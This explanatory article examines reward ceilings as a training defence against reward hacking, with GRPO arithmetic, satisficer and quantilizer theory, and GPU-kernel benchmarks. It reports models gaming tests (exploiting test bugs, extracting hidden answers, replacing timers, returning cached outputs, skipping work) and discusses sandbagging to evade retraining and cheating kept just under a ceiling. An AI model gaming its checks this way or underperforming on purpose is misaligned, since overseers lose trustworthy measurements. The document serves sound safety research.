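# Reward ceilings as a defence against reward hacking, and the risk that they teach sandbagging

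## What is reward hacking, and what is a reward ceiling?

A reward ceiling is a score above which an AI system in training gets no extra reward, or is penalised. Designers use it to discourage reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. If honest work on a task cannot score above a certain level, a higher score is a sign of cheating, and withholding extra reward for it removes some of the incentive to cheat. But a system trained to avoid high scores may also learn to hold back on work it could do honestly and well.

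### Training by score

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour that scored higher than usual becomes more likely. The system being trained is called the policy. Formally, a policy is a rule that takes a task *x* and assigns a probability to every possible response *y*. For a language model, the response might be a paragraph, a program, or a long series of computer commands. Over many rounds, the algorithm pushes the policy towards a higher expected reward, which is the average of the reward *R*(*x*, *y*) across the training tasks and the policy's responses to them.

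This procedure does not refer directly to what the designers want. For example, they may want a working program, while *R* counts the tests that the program passes. The count is a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the real aim. Countable outcomes like this now matter a good deal because many recent gains in AI reasoning came from reinforcement learning on results that a machine can verify, as IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* explains.

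Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that don't accomplish the intended task. The standard example is a hypothetical office-cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. In both cases the training algorithm is working as designed, because the trick increases the reward that the algorithm is built to increase.

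The same paper describes a slower way for a proxy to fail. Suppose a designer notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. At first, bleach use rises with cleaning, but under enough optimisation pressure the robot pours bleach down the drain. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target). Machine-learning researchers call it overoptimisation when training keeps pushing a proxy up after it has stopped tracking true quality.

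Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, measured the gap by placing language models in small text-based grid worlds and tracking both an observed reward, which the model receives, and a hidden reward, which measures how well it served the designers' aim. In a grid called Tomato Watering, the maximum is roughly 55 for the observed reward and roughly 15 for the hidden one. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one, which is consistent with the model tampering with what it sees instead of tending the tomatoes.

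A low hidden score might reflect misunderstanding rather than hacking, because the researchers had not told the models what the goal was. They checked this in another grid, Boat Race, where the aim is to complete laps. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the aim raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of the 48.42 that a related reasoning model reached without being told. So misunderstanding explains some of the gap in that grid, perhaps much of it. The training results are harder to explain this way, because the gap between the two scores grew when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the observed reward.

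### A test result that depended on how to count cheating

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long a model can keep running. The test suite has over 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

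METR counts a model as cheating when it does better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same basic agent software. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden exploits that revealed information about tests it was not supposed to see. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

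The headline figure then depended almost entirely on bookkeeping. METR's usual practice is to mark a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the same attempts as successes pushed the estimate past 270 hours, more than twenty times as long and far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Throwing the attempts out gave 71 hours, but it also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data at all, and the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Its own view, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-run trend, was that the model did not go far beyond the best existing systems. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

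GPT-5.6 Sol is not the only model that cheats, but measured cheating rates depend heavily on who is measuring. IT Brew reports that cheating probabilities on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, range from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that a separate tracker from the security company Gray Swan put Claude Opus 5.5 at only 4.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8% and OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how much cheating it observes.

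METR was testing a finished model, and its results did not feed back into training. Anyone who trains a model also has to decide how to score cheats, and the stakes are higher. If a scorer counts a cheat as a success, it misreports the model's ability, and training tends to make the cheat more common. Marking cheats as failures solves this only for the cheats that somebody catches. Mantas Mazeika, a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, told IT Brew that models can find that evading their monitors is the most efficient way to get reward. This is why a defence that works from the score alone is appealing.

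### The ceiling, defined on a small example

A coding task might have ten automatic checks, each worth a tenth of the score. The instructions are to write a function that averages a list of numbers and reports an error if the list is empty. Eight of the checks match these instructions, but the other two require the function to return zero for an empty list. Any programmer who follows the instructions will fail those two, so honest work scores at most 0.8.

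The legitimate maximum is the highest score that honest work on a task can reach. It depends only on the task, not on the policy attempting it. If a task's legitimate maximum is 0.8, it is still 0.8 when a weak but honest policy scores 0.5.

A score of 1.0 shows that something is wrong, even if nobody has read the code. The policy may have ignored the instructions and returned zero, edited the file that contains the checks, made the testing program report a pass whatever the code did, or done something similar. The score alone does not show which of these happened.

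A reward ceiling puts that knowledge to use in training. Write *s* for the score and *M* for the legitimate maximum. With a flat cap, the reward follows the score up to *M* and then stays constant:

reward = min(*s*, *M*)

With an over-ceiling penalty, the reward follows the score up to *M* and falls beyond it. One simple version subtracts a multiple *k* of the excess:

reward = *s* if *s* ≤ *M*, and *M* − *k*(*s* − *M*) if *s* > *M*, with *k* greater than zero

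Other penalties are possible, such as a drop straight to zero. With *M* = 0.8 and *k* = 2, the rewards for the coding task are as follows.

| Checks passed | Reward with no ceiling | Reward with a flat cap | Reward with an over-ceiling penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without a ceiling, the highest reward goes to a result that honest work cannot produce. The flat cap gives a perfect score the same reward as the best honest attempt, and the penalty gives it less than a mediocre honest attempt.

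Both kinds of ceiling work only if cheating can score above the legitimate maximum, and on many tasks it cannot. If a task is scored only as a success or a failure, as in METR's time-horizon estimates, an honest solution and an undetected cheat both earn the top mark, so no ceiling can separate them.

Even where the gap exists, a score under the ceiling does not show that the model was honest. In the coding task, a program that returns zero for empty lists and has faults elsewhere might pass the two contradictory checks and six of the others, and so also score 0.8. In the tomato grid, honest play earns at most about 15, so a designer might well set the ceiling there. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was 13.26, almost four times its hidden reward but still below 15, so the ceiling would have changed nothing.

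There was no ceiling to avoid, so GPT-5-mini probably stayed under 15 because it exploited the grid inefficiently. A policy could also keep its score low on purpose. In the coding task, it might rig all ten checks and then deliberately fail two, to score an innocent-looking 0.8. Hacking below the ceiling means cheating while deliberately failing enough checks to keep the score within the ceiling.

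### Two origins of sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. For example, a policy is sandbagging if it could honestly pass eight checks but deliberately submits a program that passes six. Failing the two contradictory checks is not sandbagging, even if the policy knows how to pass them, because the instructions require it to fail them.

Training itself can produce sandbagging. If the reward rule gives more reward for a lower score, the training algorithm will reinforce whatever lowered the score, as it does any other rewarded behaviour. This can happen without the policy having a hidden plan or any opinion about its overseers. A ceiling might teach this kind of sandbagging, for instance if designers set it below what honest work can achieve.

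A model might also hold back to serve its own goals. For example, it might work out that doing well on a test of dangerous abilities would lead its developers to restrict or retrain it, and deliberately answer badly. It could do this even if no reward rule encouraged it, and adjusting a ceiling would not obviously prevent it. Evaluators look for such behaviour because it would make their measurements too low. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A model can evidently cheat often without sandbagging, so finding one behaviour is not much evidence of the other.

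### The proposal of 2016

The idea of limiting reward to prevent hacking is at least a decade old. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, lists "reward capping" as one of ten preliminary approaches to reward hacking. In three sentences and without an experiment, the paper proposes a flat maximum on the reward and says it might be effective in some cases.

The cases they named are strategies with a low probability of success and an extreme payoff. A cap helps there because it shrinks the payoff. Suppose honest cleaning reliably earns the robot 8 points, while a software bug gives 10,000 points but works only once in a thousand attempts. Going for the bug earns 10 points on average, so a policy that maximises expected reward will prefer it to cleaning. With the reward capped at 8, going for the bug earns only 0.008 points on average, and the policy will prefer cleaning.

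A reward cap does not stop a cleaning robot from turning off its camera. If the robot earns reward for seeing no dirt, it gets full reward in a spotless office and the same reward in a filthy one with its camera off. Because this cheat never scores higher than honest work could, a cap low enough to affect it would reduce the reward for real cleaning just as much. The lack of a gap between the honest and cheating scores also limits penalties for exceeding the ceiling.

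The paper's remaining point is that designers may need to cap total reward, not the reward for each step. For example, a robot might earn one point per mess cleaned in an office with twenty messes, over a working day of a thousand steps. Under a cap of one point per step, it could still earn hundreds of points by repeatedly spilling something and wiping it up. A cap of twenty points for the day removes the incentive to spill, but designers can only set it if they know there were twenty messes to begin with.

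The two contradictory checks in the coding task work much like a trip wire, another item on the 2016 list. Amodei and colleagues suggested that designers could deliberately leave a plausible vulnerability in place, monitor it, and stop the system if it exploited it. They warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while still doing harm in less obvious ways, and this warning applies equally to ceilings.

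## How does a ceiling change what a policy learns?

Whether a ceiling discourages hacking depends on how much reward a score above the ceiling earns and how much the policy would have earned by working honestly. In many training methods, it also depends on the scores of the policy's other attempts at the same task.

### Four rules for the same score

Let *s* be the score on a task, between 0 and 1, and let *c* be the ceiling that the designers choose. Ideally *c* equals the legitimate maximum *M*, though designers may have to estimate it. The first three rules below are those from the earlier coding example, and the fourth is new:

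- No ceiling: reward = *s*
- Flat cap: reward = min(*s*, *c*)
- Slope: reward = *s* up to the ceiling, and *c* − *k*(*s* − *c*) above it
- Cliff: reward = *s* up to the ceiling, and −1 above it

The slope and the cliff both penalise scores over the ceiling. A score just over the ceiling gets a very small penalty under the slope, but under the cliff it gets the same penalty as a perfect score.

In the coding task with *c* = 0.8, suppose the policy's honest work currently scores *h* = 0.6, and the policy can also rig all ten checks to score 1.0. Without a ceiling, hacking yields 0.4 more reward than honest work. Under the flat cap, it still yields 0.2 more (0.8 against 0.6). A flat cap removes the incentive to hack only for a policy that can already reach the ceiling honestly, and a policy in the middle of training usually can't.

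Under the slope, the hack earns *c* − *k*(1 − *c*). This is less than the honest reward *h* only if

*k* > (*c* − *h*) / (1 − *c*)

Here that is 0.2/0.2, so *k* must be greater than 1. At exactly 1, hacking and honest work both earn 0.6. The condition gets harder to meet as honest work gets worse. A policy whose honest work scores 0.2 needs a *k* above 3, so a slope that is steep enough late in training may be too gentle at the start. A higher ceiling also requires a steeper slope. With *c* = 0.95 and honest work at 0.6, *k* must exceed 7, because scores can go only slightly above the ceiling, which limits the penalty.

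A slope is even less effective at deterring partial hacks. If the policy rigs just enough checks to score 0.9, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.9, and *k* has to exceed 2. On a task with finer scoring, *k* would have to exceed 20 to deter a hack that scored 0.81. Some hacks just over the ceiling will earn more than honest work at 0.6, however steep the slope is.

The cliff doesn't have this problem, since −1 is below anything that honest work can earn. Its drawback is that it heavily penalizes honest work if the designers set the ceiling too low. If *c* is 0.8 and an honest program passes nine checks, the program earns −1 under the cliff but would earn 0.6 under a slope with *k* = 2.

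Designers already use cliffs for other purposes. *C-GRPO* (2026), a method for training language models on questions with checkable answers, gives a reward of −1 to any response with fewer than five tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or fewer than eight different characters. The penalty is meant to stop the model from collapsing into degenerate output. It is easier to apply than a ceiling because a program can check both conditions from the response alone, whereas a ceiling requires designers to know what honest work could have scored.

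### Scoring attempts against each other

The rewards above are not what the training algorithm uses directly. A common algorithm for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics, introduced. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, 64 in that paper, and a scorer gives each attempt a reward. The algorithm then works out an advantage for each attempt:

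advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. The algorithm makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The size of the advantage determines the strength of this adjustment.

Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward, and compare each attempt's reward with that prediction. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026), the second network is typically as large as the policy, and dropping it roughly halves the memory and computing that training needs. But when each attempt is compared with its group instead, the effect of a ceiling depends on which attempts are in the group.

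Suppose a group has four attempts at the coding task. Three are honest and score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the fourth is a hack that scores 1.0. These scores could be averages over several versions of the checks. Without a ceiling, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.187, so the hack's advantage is 0.3/0.187, or about +1.60. The table gives the advantages under all four rules, with *c* = 0.8 and *k* = 2.

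| Attempt | Score | No ceiling | Flat cap | Slope | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | −1.07 | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.43 |
| Honest | 0.6 | −0.53 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +0.57 |
| Honest | 0.7 | 0.00 | +0.45 | +1.34 | +0.72 |
| Hack | 1.0 | +1.60 | +1.34 | −1.34 | −1.72 |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of attempts. Some software divides by one fewer, which would shrink every advantage in this group by about 13% without changing any signs. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, notes that this choice affects the estimate.

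The flat cap reduces the hack's advantage by only about a sixth here. It halves the hack's lead over the group mean, from 0.3 to 0.15, but it also narrows the spread of the rewards, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation offsets most of that reduction. The algorithm still reinforces the hack more than any other attempt, though the cap also raises the best honest attempt's advantage from zero to +0.45.

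Both penalties make the hack's advantage negative. For the slope, the condition on *k* is the same as before, except that *h* is now the average reward of the other attempts in the group. That average is 0.6, so *k* again has to exceed 1.

The cliff discourages the hack most strongly, but it also shrinks the differences between the honest attempts. All three get positive advantages because their rewards are far above −1. The gap between the best and worst honest attempts' advantages is 0.29 under the cliff and 1.79 under the slope. So when a group contains a hack, the policy mostly learns not to hack and learns little about which honest attempt was better.

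A larger penalty would not help. In a group of four, a single outlier can't have an advantage below −√3, or about −1.73, and the hack's advantage under the cliff is already −1.72. Replacing the −1 with −10 would change that by less than 0.01, and would leave the honest attempts almost indistinguishable, with advantages between +0.56 and +0.60. The limit is lower in larger groups (nearly −8 with 64 attempts), so the size of the penalty can matter more.

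### When every attempt reaches the cap

If all four attempts score 0.8 or more under a flat cap of 0.8, each earns exactly 0.8. Each reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, and software adds a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that groups with identical rewards provide no learning signal. The model is still penalised for drifting away from a reference model, which is often the model before this training, but that separate GRPO penalty doesn't depend on how well the attempts did.

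If all four attempts were honest, the tie doesn't matter much, since they had already done as well as the checks could measure. But two honest attempts at 0.8 and two hacks at 1.0 produce the same tie. The flat cap no longer rewards hacking, but it doesn't discourage it either. With a slope or a cliff, the honest attempts in this group would get an advantage of +1 and the hacks −1.

A penalty has no effect when every attempt in a group is a hack. If all four attempts are hacks that score 1.0, they all earn −1 under the cliff, and again every advantage is zero. This matters because, as Amodei and colleagues warned, an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop. If a policy hacks in 90% of its attempts, about 66% of groups of four will consist entirely of hacks. With groups of 64, the share falls to about 0.1%. So it helps to introduce a penalty early, before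 hacking becomes frequent, or to use large groups.

Some experimental evidence suggests that ties hinder training in practice, although it doesn't come from ceilings. Jayadas and colleagues trained a small language model (0.8 billion parameters) to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three reward rules, running each with three random seeds. One rule gave a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The other two gave partial credit for overlapping words. They expected the choice of rule to matter because it changes how often the five attempts in a group get different scores.

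At the same point in training, the all-or-nothing rule gave the worst results for every seed, even on exact matches, which that rule rewards. This fits the idea that tied groups waste training. But the experiment used one small model, the explanation is only proposed, and an earlier study cited in the paper found the opposite with larger models, where partial credit led the policy to stop giving final answers. The ties in this experiment were also mostly among wrong answers that scored zero, whereas a flat cap creates ties among the highest scores.

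### Agents that aim for "enough"

Researchers discussed a version of this problem for idealised agents well before GRPO. A maximiser looks for the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested building AI systems that satisfice. An agent that only wants enough seems to have less reason to take extreme measures.

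An agent can seek "enough" reward in two ways. It might accept any plan whose average reward reaches a target, or it might cap the reward for every outcome and then maximise the average. The cleaning robot's rare software bug yields 10 points on average. An agent with a target of 8 points on average would accept that gamble, while an agent that caps each outcome at 8 points would rather clean. Training with a flat cap works the second way, because the cap applies to each attempt before any averaging.

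The best-known argument against satisficers mainly concerns the agent with an average target. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser for the same goal would do at least as well on average, so the change is likely to count as good enough.

Some commenters replied that an agent already on course for its target has no reason to change. One of them gave a case where it does. A satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it can either take 9 or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so its average before the toss is 8.5, below its target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and average exactly 9. Before the toss, then, the satisficer can reach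 its target only by becoming a maximiser.

This doesn't show that flat caps backfire. An agent that maximises a capped reward is already a maximiser, as Armstrong acknowledged, so it cannot become one. The argument also assumes that the agent can choose to rewrite itself, but in GRPO the training algorithm changes the policy. Two simpler worries from the same literature do apply here.

A capped agent is indifferent among the ways of reaching the cap, and some of those ways may be terrible. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine telling a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. That plan may well meet the threshold, so the system has no reason to look for a more modest one. Satisficing would work if the system always found the easy plans before the extreme ones, but nothing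 guarantees that. The group with two honest attempts and two hacks is a small example of the same indifference. Once the rewards are tied, the policy's behaviour depends on its existing habits and on what it learns from other tasks.

The other worry is that a system with a capped reward may keep spending resources to become more certain that it has succeeded. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is painted pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing at least one still beats a plan with a 0.999 chance, so the AI could keep spending resources on tiny improvements in its odds. In an example from Taylor et al., a system told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips might use all its resources to make sure that it really made 1,000 and that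 its sensors weren't faulty.

A flat cap can favour a hack for the same reason, even when no exotic technology is involved. Suppose the policy has become good at the coding task. Its honest programs score 0.8 nine times out of ten and 0.6 the rest of the time, an average of 0.78. Rigging the checks works every time and earns the capped reward of 0.8. The hack earns slightly more on average, even though the ceiling is in exactly the right place and the policy is close to the best honest performance.

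GRPO can amplify this small difference. If three attempts earn 0.8 and one honest attempt slips to 0.6, the three get an advantage of about +0.58 and the slip gets −1.73. If one of the three was a hack, the algorithm reinforces it along with the others. The advantages would be practically the same if the slip had scored 0.79, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap. As the policy gets more reliable, groups like this become rarer, but the advantages in each one stay just as large.

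It is less clear how much weight to put on the more extreme examples. Taylor et al. note that many AI systems optimise mildly only because they lack the resources and abilities to do anything else, and they worried about what happens when that changes. The reliability problem in the coding task requires only a hack that fails less often than honest work, not a system with more resources or abilities.

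### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to limit optimisation, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary, trusted way of behaving, such as a human's. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction of the distribution, such as the top 10%.

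Suppose the base distribution for the coding task consists of programs that human programmers would submit, and one in a thousand of these rigs the checks. A maximiser would always choose the rigged program, because it scores highest. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has 100 programs to choose from in every thousand, one of them rigged, so it cheats 1% of the time. That is ten times as often as the programmers, but far less often than the maximiser.

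More generally, when a quantilizer picks from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in that distribution. So if actions cause some harm that the utility function leaves out, the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep expected harm within this bound.

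A reward ceiling limits how much the policy can gain from a high score, whereas a quantilizer limits how far the agent can move away from ordinary behaviour. The quantilizer therefore doesn't need to know the legitimate maximum. It can also avoid the problem of indifference, because it can't freely choose any action that is good enough. A plan that is unlikely under the base distribution, such as building a maximiser to do the job, stays unlikely however well it scores. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model also favours familiar behaviour, but a large enough reward can outweigh it, and it sets no fixed limit on how much more likely any one action can become.

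The drawback is that a quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. If 10% of the programs in the coding example were rigged, picking from the top 10% would mean cheating every time. Taylor et al. say the main difficulty is finding a distribution whose top 1% is likely to solve the task, while a random draw from it is still safe. A safe but unskilled distribution may contain hardly any good solutions. Arbital raises the related concern that if good long-run outcomes are very unlikely to begin with, a quantilizer would tend not to achieve them.

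Repeated decisions are another weak point, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One concern is that the bound loosens with each decision. If an agent quantilizes three decisions in a row at 10% each, a particular sequence of actions can become up to a thousand times as likely as it was before quantilizing. A coding agent that issues hundreds of commands would soon have no meaningful limit, unless the quantilizer chose among whole plans instead of single steps.

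### Hacks that score at or below the ceiling

The four reward rules differ only above *c*. At or below it, all of them give a reward equal to the score, whether the policy earned that score honestly or not. If the hack in the group of four had scored 0.8 instead of 1.0, the mean would be 0.65 and the hack's advantage would be +1.34 under every rule, including the cliff, no matter how steep the penalty was.

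Some hacks, like switching off the cleaning robot's camera, would stay below the ceiling even without a penalty. Others stay below it because of the penalty. Whether the penalty is a slope or a cliff, a score of exactly 0.8 gets the highest reward on the coding task, so a policy that can rig all ten checks gets the most reward by keeping its hacked score below the ceiling.

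## Can hardware limits set the ceiling?

A reward ceiling is useful only if designers know the legitimate maximum. In the coding task, they know it because two checks contradict the instructions. When the score is a program's speed, the hardware sets a maximum. A chip can do only so many calculations and move only so much data each second, so there is a minimum time in which any program can finish a fixed amount of work.

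GPU kernels are the clearest examples. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once, and a kernel is a small program that runs on it, for instance to multiply two matrices. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, and developers now use AI agents to write them. Some also use kernel speed as a reward in training. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on this kind of training, calls reward hacking a major failure mode. In one case, the model's code skipped its own kernel under a certain software setting, which inflated the measured speedup. The paper's training system therefore marks a program as incorrect if it never runs a kernel written in the required language.

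### The shortest possible runtime

In March 2026 the GPU maker NVIDIA released *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures kernels against the limits of the chip. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", the engineers' name for the fastest runtime the hardware allows. The benchmark has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. Each problem comes with a slow but correct reference program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. A submitted kernel must match the reference program's output within a small tolerance, and the benchmark then times it.

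The limit comes from a standard formula called the roofline model:

minimum runtime = the larger of (calculations ÷ calculations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

The formula takes the larger of the two times rather than their sum because a chip can calculate and move data simultaneously. For example, one problem multiplies two matrices and adds the result to a third. This requires moving about 126 megabytes of data and doing roughly 54 billion calculations, or about 427 per byte. NVIDIA's B200 chip has a memory speed of 8 terabytes per second, so moving the data takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, about 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the minimum runtime.

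NVIDIA's software works out these limits by tracing the reference program and counting its calculations and bytes. It assumes that a good kernel will combine steps where possible, so that it doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

### Scores for impossible times

The benchmark converts each runtime into a SOL score. If *T* is the kernel's measured time, *L* is the limit and *B* is the time of a baseline program, then

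SOL score = (*B* − *L*) / ((*T* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the limit scores 1, and very slow kernels score close to 0. With a limit of 50 and a baseline of 100, the formula simplifies to 50/*T*.

| Measured time | SOL score |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.5 |
| 75 | 0.67 |
| 50 (the limit) | 1 |
| 40 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 50 |

If the limit is right, a program that does the work cannot achieve the last three times. But the formula still gives them scores, and the score grows without bound as the time approaches zero. If the score were used as a training reward without safeguards, impossible results would earn the most. Improving from the baseline to the limit, which might take an expert weeks, would add 0.5 to the reward, while faking a time of 10 would add 4.5.

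The formula behaves differently with other baselines. If the baseline is 200 and the limit is still 50, the highest possible score is 1.5, at a time of zero. If the baseline is 80, the score grows without bound as the time falls towards 20 and is negative below that, so a time of 10 scores −3. With this second baseline, a training algorithm would punish some impossible times and reward others enormously, and the difference would have nothing to do with cheating.

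Lin and colleagues designed the score for times at or above the limit. They treat a faster time as an audit signal, and check both the submission for reward hacking and the limit for errors. (Whether to audit such results or penalise them is a separate design choice.)

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Huawei's benchmark for its own AI chips, uses the same formula with a more detailed limit. It covers 53 operations and 1,060 test cases. It divides the chip into six units that can work at the same time, some for arithmetic and others for moving data. For each way of organising the work, the busiest unit determines the shortest possible runtime, and the limit is the lowest of these runtimes.

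Gao and colleagues flag speed scores above 1 for review but do not cap them. The review matters because they also present the benchmark's overall score as a reward signal for agents that write kernels. A submission gets 20 points for compiling, 30 for correct outputs, and 50 times its speed score. A kernel that passed every correctness test with a speed score of 5 would get 300 points on a scale meant to end at 100. Training on these scores before anyone had reviewed them would strongly reinforce whatever produced the 300.

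Under a flat cap at 1, a hack would still earn more than typical honest work, as in the coding task. NVIDIA's own kernel-writing agents, for example, had a median SOL score of 0.732, measured against the original PyTorch programs.

The penalty can be larger here than in the coding task, because scores can go much further above the ceiling. With the slope, a fake time of 10 would earn less than 0.732 if *k* were greater than about 0.07. For a fake time of 40, which is closer to the limit, *k* would have to be greater than about 1.1.

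### How the agents cheated

NVIDIA used AI agents to write its baseline programs, and Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking. The most common hack, in 6.4% of all submissions, was to calculate at lower precision than the problem required and convert the result back. Another 3.3% replaced the functions that measured their runtime. About 2.5% moved work to a queue that the timer didn't measure, and 1.6% saved the correct answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. The rest used rarer hacks, such as skipping the calculation after passing the first check.

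Lin and colleagues caught these submissions with checks during each run and a language model that read the code. They classified the hacks by method, not by whether the measured time beat the limit, but the methods give some idea of which hacks could beat it.

A kernel that uses less precise numbers still does all the steps, only faster. If it was inefficient to begin with, it may well stay slower than the hardware limit. A program that replaces the timer can report any runtime, including one just above the limit.

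Returning a saved answer beats the limit on some problems but not on others. In the matrix example, copying the saved result would take at most about 0.03 milliseconds, half the minimum runtime for honest work. But suppose the task is to double every number in a long list. An honest kernel reads one list and writes another of the same length, and so does a program that copies a saved answer. Both have the same minimum runtime, so the copy can be faster than an inefficient honest kernel without beating the limit. This situation may be common, since data movement rather than arithmetic sets the limit in 63% of the cases in CANN Bench.

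### How much would a ceiling catch?

Another NVIDIA team tested a hardware limit as a cheating detector. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave agents 59 kernel problems, with about 40 attempts at each. The agents used three OpenAI models and several set-ups. The researchers then applied three checks. The first flagged any runtime more than 10% below the hardware limit. The second used a language model to compare the code with a description of its intended work. The third looked for attempts that only called PyTorch's existing functions instead of writing a new kernel.

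The hardware check rarely flagged anything. Hari and colleagues concluded that most cheating attempts were too slow to beat the physical limit. The three checks together removed between 7 and 314 attempts per set-up, most of which a ceiling alone would have missed.

Those missed attempts made a large difference to the results. In one set-up with GPT-5.2, the average speedup over PyTorch was 2.85 times after filtering and 5.34 times without it. Cheating nearly doubled the apparent performance, but the average was still well below the 7.46 times that kernels running exactly at the hardware limit would have reached.

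The hacks help explain this. Some kernels left out a step, such as adding a constant to each result. Others calculated part of the output and filled the rest with zeros. If a correct kernel takes three times the minimum runtime, skipping a third of its work reduces that to twice the minimum. The hacked kernel earns a higher reward despite its wrong output, and its runtime is still physically possible.

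Kernels written without cheating also tend to run far below the hardware limit, which leaves room for hacks that a ceiling would miss. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, tested six coding agents on 30 operations from Alibaba's live AI services. The best agent reached only 10.7% of the hardware limit overall. A kernel at that level could become about nine times as fast by cheating and still stay under the ceiling. As agents get better at writing kernels, this gap should shrink and more hacks should cross the limit.

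Some shortcuts in Alibaba's test did not involve unusual speed. One model, Qwen3.7-Max, produced correct output 84.8% of the time but used the required kernel language only 43.8% of the time. Much of the difference came from calling ordinary PyTorch functions, which raises the correctness score without bringing the runtime near the hardware limit.

A hardware limit can still help even when a kernel's runtime is plausible. Hari and colleagues gave their language-model reviewer the analysis behind each limit, which listed the work a legitimate kernel should do, so the reviewer could look for missing work.

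### Large speedups are a poor substitute

A ceiling on speedup might seem simpler, but treating anything over 1,000 times faster than the reference as cheating could reject genuine improvements. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write three kernels for a public benchmark that uses PyTorch programs as the reference. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, they report both false and apparently genuine speedups of more than 1,000 times.

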